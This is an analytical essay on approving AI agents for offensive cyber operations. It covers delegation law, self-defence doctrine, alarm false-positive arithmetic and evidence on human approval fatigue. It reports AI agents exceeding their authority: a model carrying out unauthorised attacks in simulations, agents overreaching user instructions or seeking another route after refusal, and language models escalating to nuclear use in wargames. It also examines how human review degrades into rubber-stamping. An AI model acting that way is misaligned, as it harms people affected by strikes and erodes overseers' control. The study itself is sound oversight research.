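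An approval can also specify only an area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

### Delegation under NSPM-13

Governments can also widen an approval by letting a lower rank give it. In the United States, the main instrument for cyber operations is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump issued in 2018. The 2012 directive it replaced required several departments, including Defense and State, to agree to an offensive cyber operation. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, described operations under that process as "frozen solid".

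NSPM-13 is classified, but Ney disclosed that it allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, adds that whoever receives the authority also makes coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. Some decisions always stay with the president.

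According to Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, the delegation covers only actions that fall below the "use of force" and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic impact. He thought the words "time-sensitive" might narrow it further, but outsiders don't know how strictly the department reads them. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) reports that the August 2026 memorandum, which lets vetted private companies hack those networks, sets a similar limit on effects and requires written approval. A company must also stop the operation if it finds that it has hit an American system by mistake.

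Shutting down the foreign server for six hours would probably fall below NSPM-13's ceiling, but it might not if the server held a hospital's medication records. So the officer can't be sure who has to approve the operation until someone finds out what the server does, and the hour in the agent's forecast may be too short for that.

Most of what is known about later changes comes from unnamed officials. Before 2022 the Department of Defense could override the State Department's objection to an operation without giving a reason and without the White House knowing. Lin, citing the Washington Post, writes that the Biden administration planned to make the Defense Department keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons. In November 2022 CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported that the Defense Department had kept key parts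 of its powers. The White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and other agencies could object through a "documented dispute resolution process". The revised memorandum then went to President Biden for review.

Four people told DiMolfetta that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 alongside its new cyber strategy (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*). The administration does not appear to have published a result.

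Secrecy makes it hard to test whether the limits are "well-defined". Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place, which is some evidence that the limits are real. Lin wanted the government to publish examples of what it had and had not delegated. He thought only the president should approve operations that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control.

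None of these descriptions mentions AI agents. A president could delegate to the Secretary of Defense, who delegates to a commander, who writes a standing instruction for an agent. The agent could then launch an attack that none of the three had approved.

### Permitted operating domains

Engineers and regulators of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the idea to AI agents that defend an organisation's network. Their permitted domain has four dimensions: the assets the agent may act on (A), the time windows (T), the sensitivity of the data involved (D) and the permitted responses (P). They write it as

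ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The right-hand side is the set of all possible combinations of the four, and the domain is the subset the organisation selects. If the organisation listed permitted assets and permitted responses separately, the agent could pair any listed asset with any listed response. By selecting combinations, the organisation can let the agent disconnect a test machine but only raise an alert about the payroll server.

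In the paper's worked example, the agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate individual machines that are not in live use, but it may not cancel logins across the whole organisation. When information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent can no longer contain a threat on its own and must propose the action to a person.

People can also set conditions in advance for widening the domain. For example, the agent might temporarily be allowed to isolate a live machine if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh evidence that the relevant systems are trustworthy. This partly meets the demand for speed because people approve the exception before the emergency.

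Kang and colleagues test the framework on invented scenarios, not in a working security centre. In one, an agent mistakes an approved bulk transfer of files for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. The audit shows that the agent acted outside its domain because nobody had entered the transfer in the schedule. The audit can establish responsibility, but only after customers have lost their service. Written limits prevent such a mistake only if the agent has current information and is blocked from acting without it.

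The proposal covers only defence, and extending it to the grid agent's attack would be difficult. A defender can list its own machines in advance, but an attacker often learns what a foreign network contains only after getting in, so the domain would have to exclude everything the agent hasn't positively identified. Kang and colleagues also give the agent more freedom to take actions it can quickly reverse. A defender can reconnect its own machine within minutes, but an agent that shuts down a foreign server may lose access to it, so fewer of its actions would qualify as reversible.

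### Wide approvals against narrow ones

During the dispute over NSPM-13, former Department of Defense officials defended wide approvals. They argued in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* that consulting the White House and other agencies case by case would slow operations, make them less likely to succeed and put secrecy at risk. An unnamed source credited faster decisions with "a bunch of good wins" for Cyber Command against Russian operations but didn't describe any. Former State Department and White House officials replied that the benefit of involving other agencies outweighed the delay. Lin makes a better argument for wide approvals: most cyber operations have small effects that the attacker can control to a considerable degree, so sending every one to the president makes little sense.

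That debate was about giving authority to people. A colonel with wide authority still judges each target, and may hesitate over a server that looks as if it belongs to a hospital. If the colonel passes that authority to an AI agent, no person makes that judgment. In AISI's simulations, a model carried out attacks that nobody had authorised. Even a perfect record for NSPM-13 would therefore be little evidence that wide approvals are safe for AI.

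The drawback of narrow approvals is that every new server means another request, and an officer who gets forty requests in a night may stop reading them. Oktenli accepts that slowing the machine to human speed would concede an advantage to the enemy. He would let an agent act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, but require a person's approval for actions that risk irreversible harm. If approval didn't arrive within a set time, the agent would abort. He argues that commanders will use agents more readily if they can limit them, which is plausible, but he presents no trials.

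Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* takes a more cautious view of the private hacking programme, whose agents might run with little or no human input after receiving a task. It recommends restricting AI operations to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, and telling Congress whenever an operation exceeds its limits. This reporting duty would be a reason to keep approvals narrow, because nobody can show that an agent exceeded an instruction as broad as "keep the grid safe".

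For the grid unit, the commander could let the agent block traffic and isolate machines on the grid's own network for a month. For foreign systems, the 02:00 approval could cover the first server and up to two more that take over the same probing before 08:00, with the same effects and stop conditions. The agent would interrupt the commander less often without gaining the power to decide what counts as a threat. An intruder who guessed the arrangement could still route the probing through a hospital's computer, hoping the agent would shut it down. So the agent would have to establish what each new server does before acting against it, and ask the commander if it couldn't.

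## Preemptive attacks and emergency exceptions

Even a narrow approval to disable the foreign server tonight permits a preemptive attack, because nobody has yet attacked the grid. The approval shows who made the decision, but it can't make the attack lawful. A state that uses force first has to justify it as self-defence, and states disagree about how early the right to self-defence begins.

### What the law allows before an attack

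The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a review of national positions, found that most states reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force allows self-defence, but no other state has publicly taken that view of cyber operations.

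A hack that crashed aircraft would count as an armed attack under almost any interpretation, but it is less clear whether one that caused a blackout would. Singapore would include a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure, while France doubts that limited or reversible effects are enough. France also noted in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack, according to the collection of national positions in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*.

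Lawyers also disagree about the word "occurs". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, describes a school, including Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, that holds that a state may not use force in self-defence until it has suffered an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam reply that it would be irrational to make a state wait until it has been attacked. They rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding, which allows force against an imminent attack.

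The classic test of imminence comes from a raid in 1837. The steamboat Caroline had been helping rebels in Canada, so Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States at night, drove off its crew and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote to the British that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

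Taken literally, those words would make human authorisation impossible. An officer needs time to deliberate before authorising a strike, but having that time, say half an hour, would make the strike unlawful. A more sensible reading is that there must be no time for any other measure that would work, which allows a person to decide whether such a measure exists.

The Tallinn Manual, which legal experts wrote for a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, also accepts self-defence against an imminent armed attack. It binds no state, though many governments draw on it. Most of its experts thought Webster's standard would usually be unworkable in cyberspace, where a defender can rarely predict when an attack will start and the damage may be immediate. They would allow a state to act if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself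 effectively. Lawyers call this the "last window of opportunity".

Australia supports the last-window test. Its attorney-general asked in 2017 whether a state had to wait until the moment a devastating cyberattack begins. France accepts preemptive force only against an attack about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner". Germany also requires imminence but says that a strike on someone who "has not yet initiated an attack" isn't lawful self-defence, which leaves little room for striking first. The 55 members of the African Union call the question controversial and favour a restrictive reading.

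The Australian question is a good one, but the last-window test requires the defender to judge what the attacker has decided, and a server probing a gateway is little evidence of that. Hayward (2017) is more optimistic, concluding in *Evaluating the "Imminence" of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the more likely a cyberattack is to count as an armed attack, the more likely the victim is to detect it well before launch. If he is right, commanders facing the gravest threats will usually have time to decide. But he wrote before AI agents could shorten the preparations, and a state can see preparations without knowing whether anyone will use them.

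For the grid unit, necessity matters more than imminence. Force is lawful only if the state can't effectively prevent the attack without it. If shutting the gateways would keep the intruders out, the unit may not use force against the server, even if the intrusion is a minute away.

A six-hour shutdown may be too mild to count as force, as the commander might argue, but it can still be unlawful, for example as an intervention in another state's affairs. The usual justification would be that it is a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful response to another state's unlawful act. That justification does not cover a response to a forecast that some state will act unlawfully within the hour, because the unlawful act has not yet happened.

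### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the agent has observed 10,000 unusual events around the grid's network, and 50 of them are real preparations for an attack. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The numbers are invented, but they are generous to the detector. The calculation is:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- false alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
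- share of alarms that are real: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 199) ≈ 0.19

Roughly one alarm in five is real, even though the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks. Harmless events outnumber real preparations by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. An officer who has heard the 95 per cent figure could easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm is real.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many events are real and on the rate of false flags. If 500 of the 10,000 events were real, as they might be during a war, about 71 per cent of alarms would be real. If only the original 50 were real but the engineers cut the rate of false flags from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be real, and one strike in six would still hit someone who was not preparing an attack.

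A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 45 of the real alarms and only four of the false ones, so 92 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real. But two detectors that learned from the same data or read the same logs will tend to make the same mistakes. A Lieber Institute panel warned that an enemy might also cause errors by corrupting a military AI system's training data. The panel concluded that states need to plan for machine error earlier and more often than they do now.

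Alarms that are right about one time in five may be good enough for defence. If the agent blocked the sources of all 247 alarms, it would cut off 199 harmless connections, which operators could restore after checking them. If it struck all 247 sources, it would attack 199 machines that posed no threat, and some of the affected governments might strike back. Even the true alarms show only that somebody is preparing an intrusion, perhaps to steal data, and no state can treat ordinary data theft as an armed attack.

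### When the server belongs to someone else

A true alarm can also lead to an attack on the wrong target. The United States has pointed out that an attacker can pose as someone else, or alter data so that an operation seems to come from another place. If half of the real preparations ran through machines hijacked without their owners' knowledge, only about 24 of the 247 alarms, or one in ten, would lead to the attacker's own equipment.

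In its statement in the Cyber Law Toolkit, the Dutch government asks for convincing proof of where an attack came from and who is behind it before a state responds with force. Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, likewise require credible evidence of both. They note that the International Court of Justice has rejected even "highly suggestive" evidence, although lawyers dispute how strict the standard should be. An IP address and a resemblance to an earlier intrusion would probably not be enough.

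Gill and Ducheine also explain that a state doesn't lose its right to self-defence by taking time to identify the attacker, gather its forces or consult allies. It must act within a reasonable time, but it doesn't have to act instantly. A commander who feared losing the right might otherwise strike early.

If the intruders aren't working for the state where the server is located, the unit faces another disputed legal question. The United States holds that a victim may use force on that state's territory without its consent if that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attack. France and Brazil reject this. Even under the American view, the victim must first make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain consent, so somebody has to call the other government. That government may be able to get the hospital or hosting company to unplug the machine, but it won't have the chance if an AI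 agent has already disabled the server based on its own forecast.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries during crises. The results so far don't support the hope that an advanced model would weigh such doubts more calmly than a frightened officer.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, and GPT-4 with and without safety training. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, so the study is now mainly of historical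 interest.

Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven newer models questions based on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios, without simulating how the crises would unfold. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A commander who asked for advice could therefore get a more aggressive answer because the department had bought a different model.

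For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model chose to surrender or give way fully. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This matters for first strikes because the last-window test also involves a deadline.

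These figures don't predict how often a real system would strike first. There were only 21 games, and the designers chose the options, stakes and wording. A model offered nuclear weapons as an option may treat using them as a move in a game, and it has no voters, allies or family to consider. A comparison with humans helps a little. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional US–China crisis with 214 national security experts and found that models broadly agreed with them, but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The models in the 2026 study were far more capable than those of 2024 but no more reluctant to escalate, so a government can't assume that better models will escalate less.

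### Are humans too slow?

On the grid's own network, where seconds count and mistakes are easy to undo, the agent can block traffic under a standing approval.

A first strike abroad is different because it usually needs preparation. In *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026), Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue that AI is turning cyber operations into strategic weapons, but they accept that attackers have had to build and maintain secret access long before causing any effect. A small change on the target's side could cut off that access. If the grid unit has no way into the foreign server, the agent must first find one, and a commander can consider the request while it looks.

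Bahrami and colleagues also give the best argument against relying on this delay. An AI system could watch a target continuously, adapt when its software changes and keep several access routes open. The unit could then attack whenever it chose, and the commander's decision would be the only step left. They cite two attacks on Iranian petrol stations, which they attribute to Israel, as evidence that states can already hold access in reserve. The first disabled about 80 per cent of the stations in October 2021, and the second about 70 per cent in December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defences.

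The argument deserves serious consideration, although its lead authors work for the technology company Cisco and for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI agents. However, their own cases suggest that people had time to decide. The authors emphasise that the attacks followed political events, which implies that somebody chose the moment. In the 2022 attack on an Iranian steel mill, the attackers reportedly watched live camera footage to make sure the floor was clear before causing a spill of molten steel, a check that an AI system acting quickly might skip.

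A unit that has weeks to prepare access also has time to prepare an approval. The commander could authorise the agent to stop a particular server from transmitting for one hour if that server sends a shutdown command to the grid. The agent would then respond within seconds to an attack that had already begun. A human would have chosen the target, the effect and the trigger, with time to find out who owned the machine. An approval that let the agent strike whenever it predicted an attack would be much more dangerous, because four out of five of its alarms could be false.

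One difficult case remains, when no prior approval covers the target and the commander can't be reached. Suppose an unfamiliar server begins sending commands that could wreck a transformer within ten minutes. The operators can't shut the gateways because they need the same links to keep hospitals supplied. The unit has a quick way into the server, and people could die if it waits. If a government doesn't provide for this case, its officers are more likely to break the rule.

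That doesn't mean every state should let AI systems respond to other AI systems on their own. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, an opinion column, warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. It recommends treaties to verify that a human is on the loop. But a human on the loop couldn't halt an exchange that lasts milliseconds. If the column is right about the speed, a person needs to approve the first strike before the exchange begins.

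### The emergency exception in PPD-20

An emergency exception lets someone act before getting the usual approval. The best public example is in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), the 2012 US directive on cyber operations that NSPM-13 replaced. The Guardian published the directive on 7 June 2013 after receiving it from Edward Snowden, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

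The directive divided operations into "offensive" and "defensive cyber effects operations". The Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed* reported that both could target foreign networks, so "defensive" described an operation's purpose, not its location. Shutting down the foreign server to protect the grid could count as defensive under PPD-20, even though the unit would be breaking into someone else's machine.

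Under the normal procedure, the president had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense, or another agency head with suitable powers, could order an "emergency cyber action" without waiting for the president. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as the directive is titled, set these main conditions:

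- an imminent threat or ongoing attack endangered lives, or threatened lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions;
- there was no time to obtain the president's approval;
- network defence and law enforcement would not be enough, or would come too late;
- the action was unlikely to have significant consequences and was meant to be non-lethal;
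- its size, scope and duration went no further than the threat required.

The exception changed who gave the approval, but a cabinet-level official still had to consider the particular threat and make these findings. A government could do the same for AI agents by naming a few senior officers who can approve an emergency action when the commander can't be reached, with at least one of them always on duty. The agent could prepare the evidence and the operation while the duty officer was reading. If nobody answered, it would keep blocking attacks at home but would not strike.

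The condition about network defence is the main limit on the emergency exception. It would have ruled out a strike on the probing server, because the agent could shut the gateways. The transformer case might meet the condition. Without it, the word "imminent" would restrict the agent very little, since the agent could cite any of 247 alarms to justify a strike.

PPD-20 also had weaknesses. The official who wanted to act decided whether the conditions were met and predicted the consequences. Outsiders couldn't tell how often anyone used the exception, because even the words "emergency cyber actions" were classified, as The Week's *What's an 'emergency cyber action'?* noted. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) acknowledged that it couldn't discuss the whole policy because of secrecy.

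After President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in 2018, WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reported a White House cybersecurity official's claim that its replacement was much quicker and had brought "operational success". CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* describes complaints that PPD-20 was slow. But PPD-20 already let officials act at once in an emergency, so these complaints were probably mostly about planned operations. They are weak evidence that human approval is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

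### Keeping the exception from becoming the rule

If an exception is easier to use than the ordinary procedure, people will use it when there is no emergency. Directive 3000.09's waiver for "urgent military need" could be misused in the same way. Four conditions would make this harder.

The action must have a defensive purpose, which means stopping a specific attack that has begun or is about to begin and that the unit can't stop with measures on its own network. Retaliating for a past intrusion doesn't qualify, and neither does destroying tools that somebody might use in a future attack. For AI agents, it would be safer to require that the attack has already begun. The unit would sometimes have to accept some initial damage, but a command that has reached the transformer is much better evidence of an attack than a forecast is.

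The action must also have the smallest effect that will stop the attack. The agent may not shut down a server if ending one program on it would stop the attack, and it may not wipe the disks if shutting down the server would be enough. Reversibility matters most in an emergency because the duty officer has had the least time to find out whose server it is.

The authority should expire quickly, say after two hours or when the attack stops, whichever comes first. To continue, the unit would have to apply through the ordinary procedure, and the duty officer shouldn't be able to renew the exception. Otherwise the commander could use a series of two-hour exceptions in place of the thirty-day approval he or she failed to get. France takes a similar view of self-defence as a whole, holding that force is provisional and that a state must suspend it once the UN Security Council takes over or the attack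 has ended.

Finally, someone outside the unit must review every use of the exception within days. Article 51 similarly requires a state to report its use of self-defence to the Security Council. Brazil's statement on cyber operations quotes the International Court of Justice as saying that a missing report may indicate whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence. The grid unit's reviewer should see the original alarm, the evidence about the server's owner, the duty officer's reasons and the actual damage.

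The reviewer should also examine the alarms on which the unit chose not to strike. If no attack followed 40 of the last 50, although the agent had rated each a near-certain attack, the next duty officer needs to know that before another alarm comes in.

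## Whether the person approving can judge the request

The duty officer sees the grid agent's request to disable the foreign server as a few lines on a screen: an address, a proposed effect and the agent's reasons for classifying the server as a threat. The officer can click "approve" without understanding any of it, and the log will still record that a human authorised the attack.

No published study appears to have measured how well officers judge such requests. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people identifying aircraft with AI advice or supervising AI agents that do office work and programming, and from accounts of targeting in Gaza and Ukraine.

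### How approval becomes a formality

After a long run of requests, "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Of the 16 users of AI agents in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. A tired officer could sign the thirty-day approval for the same reason.

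Lack of time also limits how well an officer can judge a request. In thirty seconds, the officer can check that the address in the request matches the one in the alarm, but can't find out who owns the machine.

Even an officer with plenty of time usually sees only what the agent has selected. If the agent wrongly concludes that a server is hostile, it will submit the traffic behind that conclusion and may leave out a clinic's booking page on the same machine. Dotterrer and colleagues add that operators often can't tell why an agent acted as it did. Some requests barely describe the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of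 those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

The person approving may also feel pressure to agree, even when no superior is pushing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An officer who refuses a request to shut down a server may get another a minute later to delete its administrator's account, and then one to cut its connection. The officer has to refuse each request separately, and approving any one of them would end the interruptions.

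### Reviewers and mistakes

Suppose a state runs many such agents, which together send 600 requests an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes.

- work arriving each hour: 600 × 3 = 1,800 minutes
- reviewers needed: 1,800 ÷ 60 = 30

All 30 approvers would have to work without pause. If each rested for ten minutes an hour, the state would need 36 on duty at a time, and 108 in total to cover a day in eight-hour shifts. With only five on duty, each request would get 30 seconds, and a rule that "a human must approve each attack" would permit that.

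Even careful reviewers make mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 requests should be refused and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, they will wrongly approve 8.

- requests that should be refused: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20
- requests caught: 0.60 × 20 = 12
- wrongful attacks approved: 20 − 12 = 8

At 600 requests an hour, the reviewers would decide 1,000 requests in 100 minutes, wrongly approving those eight attacks. If they made no other mistakes, the state could truthfully report that they had decided 99.2 per cent of requests correctly.

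The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure may be higher. In the earlier example of the grid's detector, 199 of 247 alarms were false. If the agent turned every alarm into a request to strike, reviewers who caught 60 per cent of the false ones would still approve about 80 attacks on machines that posed no threat.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the officer approves a strike because the agent recommends it, despite signs that the agent is wrong. In an error of omission, the officer misses a problem, such as the clinic's booking page, because the agent didn't mention it.

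People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Teaching officers to distrust the agent is therefore not enough, because sometimes the agent will warn them that an attack would affect a hospital.

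In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people defer to recommendations from an AI or a human analyst. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to look at an image of a partly hidden aircraft and had to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

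The estimated chance of switching answers after an AI's advice was 19 per cent among people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29 per cent among those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. People also switched more often when the image was harder. These figures measure deference rather than error, since the advice was sometimes right. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more deferential, although the experiment didn't test training.

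In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the AI was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time, and the public about 18 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

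This is encouraging for armies and is evidence that soldiers don't simply obey machines. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible if the description is true.

But cadets aren't experienced officers, and the researchers couldn't establish that training caused the difference. The participants could also see the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their error analysis because one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. An officer who has only the agent's summary of a foreign server is closer to the position of participants in those excluded rounds.

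A more accurate agent may make an officer more likely to approve a bad request, because after 200 good requests the officer has little reason to expect that the next one will be bad. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### People supervising AI agents

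Experiments with AI agents come closer to the officer's task, because participants have to permit or refuse an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

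Participants who approved every action individually spent about eight seconds on each decision and still allowed 40 per cent of the overreach. Other participants first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the agent put to them. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had, although the group with standing rules had blocked less. An officer's own confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review works. Nobody's safety depended on these decisions, however, and an officer asked to approve an attack on a foreign server may take more care than these participants did.

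Better information helps the person approving judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Many of the violations could not be seen in the request itself. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling that file with data the user had said not to share. In a cyber operation, an equivalent would be an agent asking to restart a program on a foreign server after learning ten steps earlier that a clinic's records depended on that program.

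When participants saw only a bare description of the action, they approved 55 per cent of the bad requests. The rate fell to 32.5 per cent when they saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps and the user's original instructions. It was 24.2 per cent when the screen also summarised the combined consequence of those steps, though this further drop could be chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the bare description, 39 with the log and 33 with the summary. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants missed 7 of 30 with either the log or the summary. The improvement from adding the log was still large, and a military unit could add one without new science.

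Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, while their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not directly measure its quality.

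The most alarming figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this proves little. Anthropic therefore also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for these requests, and the check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

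The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. The automated check's success doesn't carry over to cyber attacks either, because the check looks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a properly approved attack may be all three. Even for ordinary software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

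Here is what the catch rates from these studies would mean for the 20 bad requests in the calculation.

| Reviewers | Bad requests refused | Wrongful attacks approved, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the calculation | 60% | 8 |
| Yan, approving each action | 60% | 8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare description | 45% | 11 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 76% | 5 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 17 |

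None of these people was a cyber officer, so the last column is an illustration, not a forecast. The volunteers who saw a bad request every second time caught far more than the testers who saw only one bad request in a whole session. The studies differed in many other ways, but like the testers, real reviewers would probably see few bad requests.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, and that its rules required analysts to check independently that each target was lawful.

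Kahn and her co-authors think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They rely on a later Washington Post investigation and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine nevertheless treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as something already observed, but gives no details.

Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long each review took and what the reviewer saw. If Kahn and her co-authors are right, the human decision that mattered was the commander's choice of confidence threshold. A commander who accepts 90 per cent confidence accepts that about one target in ten may be wrong, even if the system's confidence scores are accurate. A reviewer who has to apply that threshold could spend an hour on each target and still approve those errors.

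The Cipher Brief's article reports that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and that people validate the targets. It raises the question of when exhausted staff will begin to rubber-stamp them. At three minutes each, 12,000 checks would take 600 hours, a normal working week for 15 people. An army can find 15 people, so the volume doesn't prove that review has become a formality. But the work probably arrives in bursts, and the same staff also have to allocate scarce munitions. The article gives no refusal rates, review times or error counts that could show when rubber-stamping begins.

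Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without waiting for a person to approve each interception. The article's justification is that people could die in a mass attack if the system had to wait. That reason applies to defence and doesn't support hurried approvals for attacks abroad.

Evidence from the two wars also may not apply to cyber operations, because an analyst can often recognise a tank on video but can't see who owns a server.

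### Remedies

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, because software can keep the "approve" button inactive for three minutes. No experiment seems to have tested such a delay for AI requests, and evidence from related settings is mixed. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw more information took longer and made fewer mistakes, but those with the summary were quicker and more accurate than those with the log. As the programmers followed by Yu and colleagues gained experience, their median time to return a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 and they wrote fewer comments, though much of that time was probably spent in a queue. A delay gives the officer time to think about the request but doesn't ensure that they use it that way. Its most reliable effect may be to stop anyone from approving more than 20 requests an hour.

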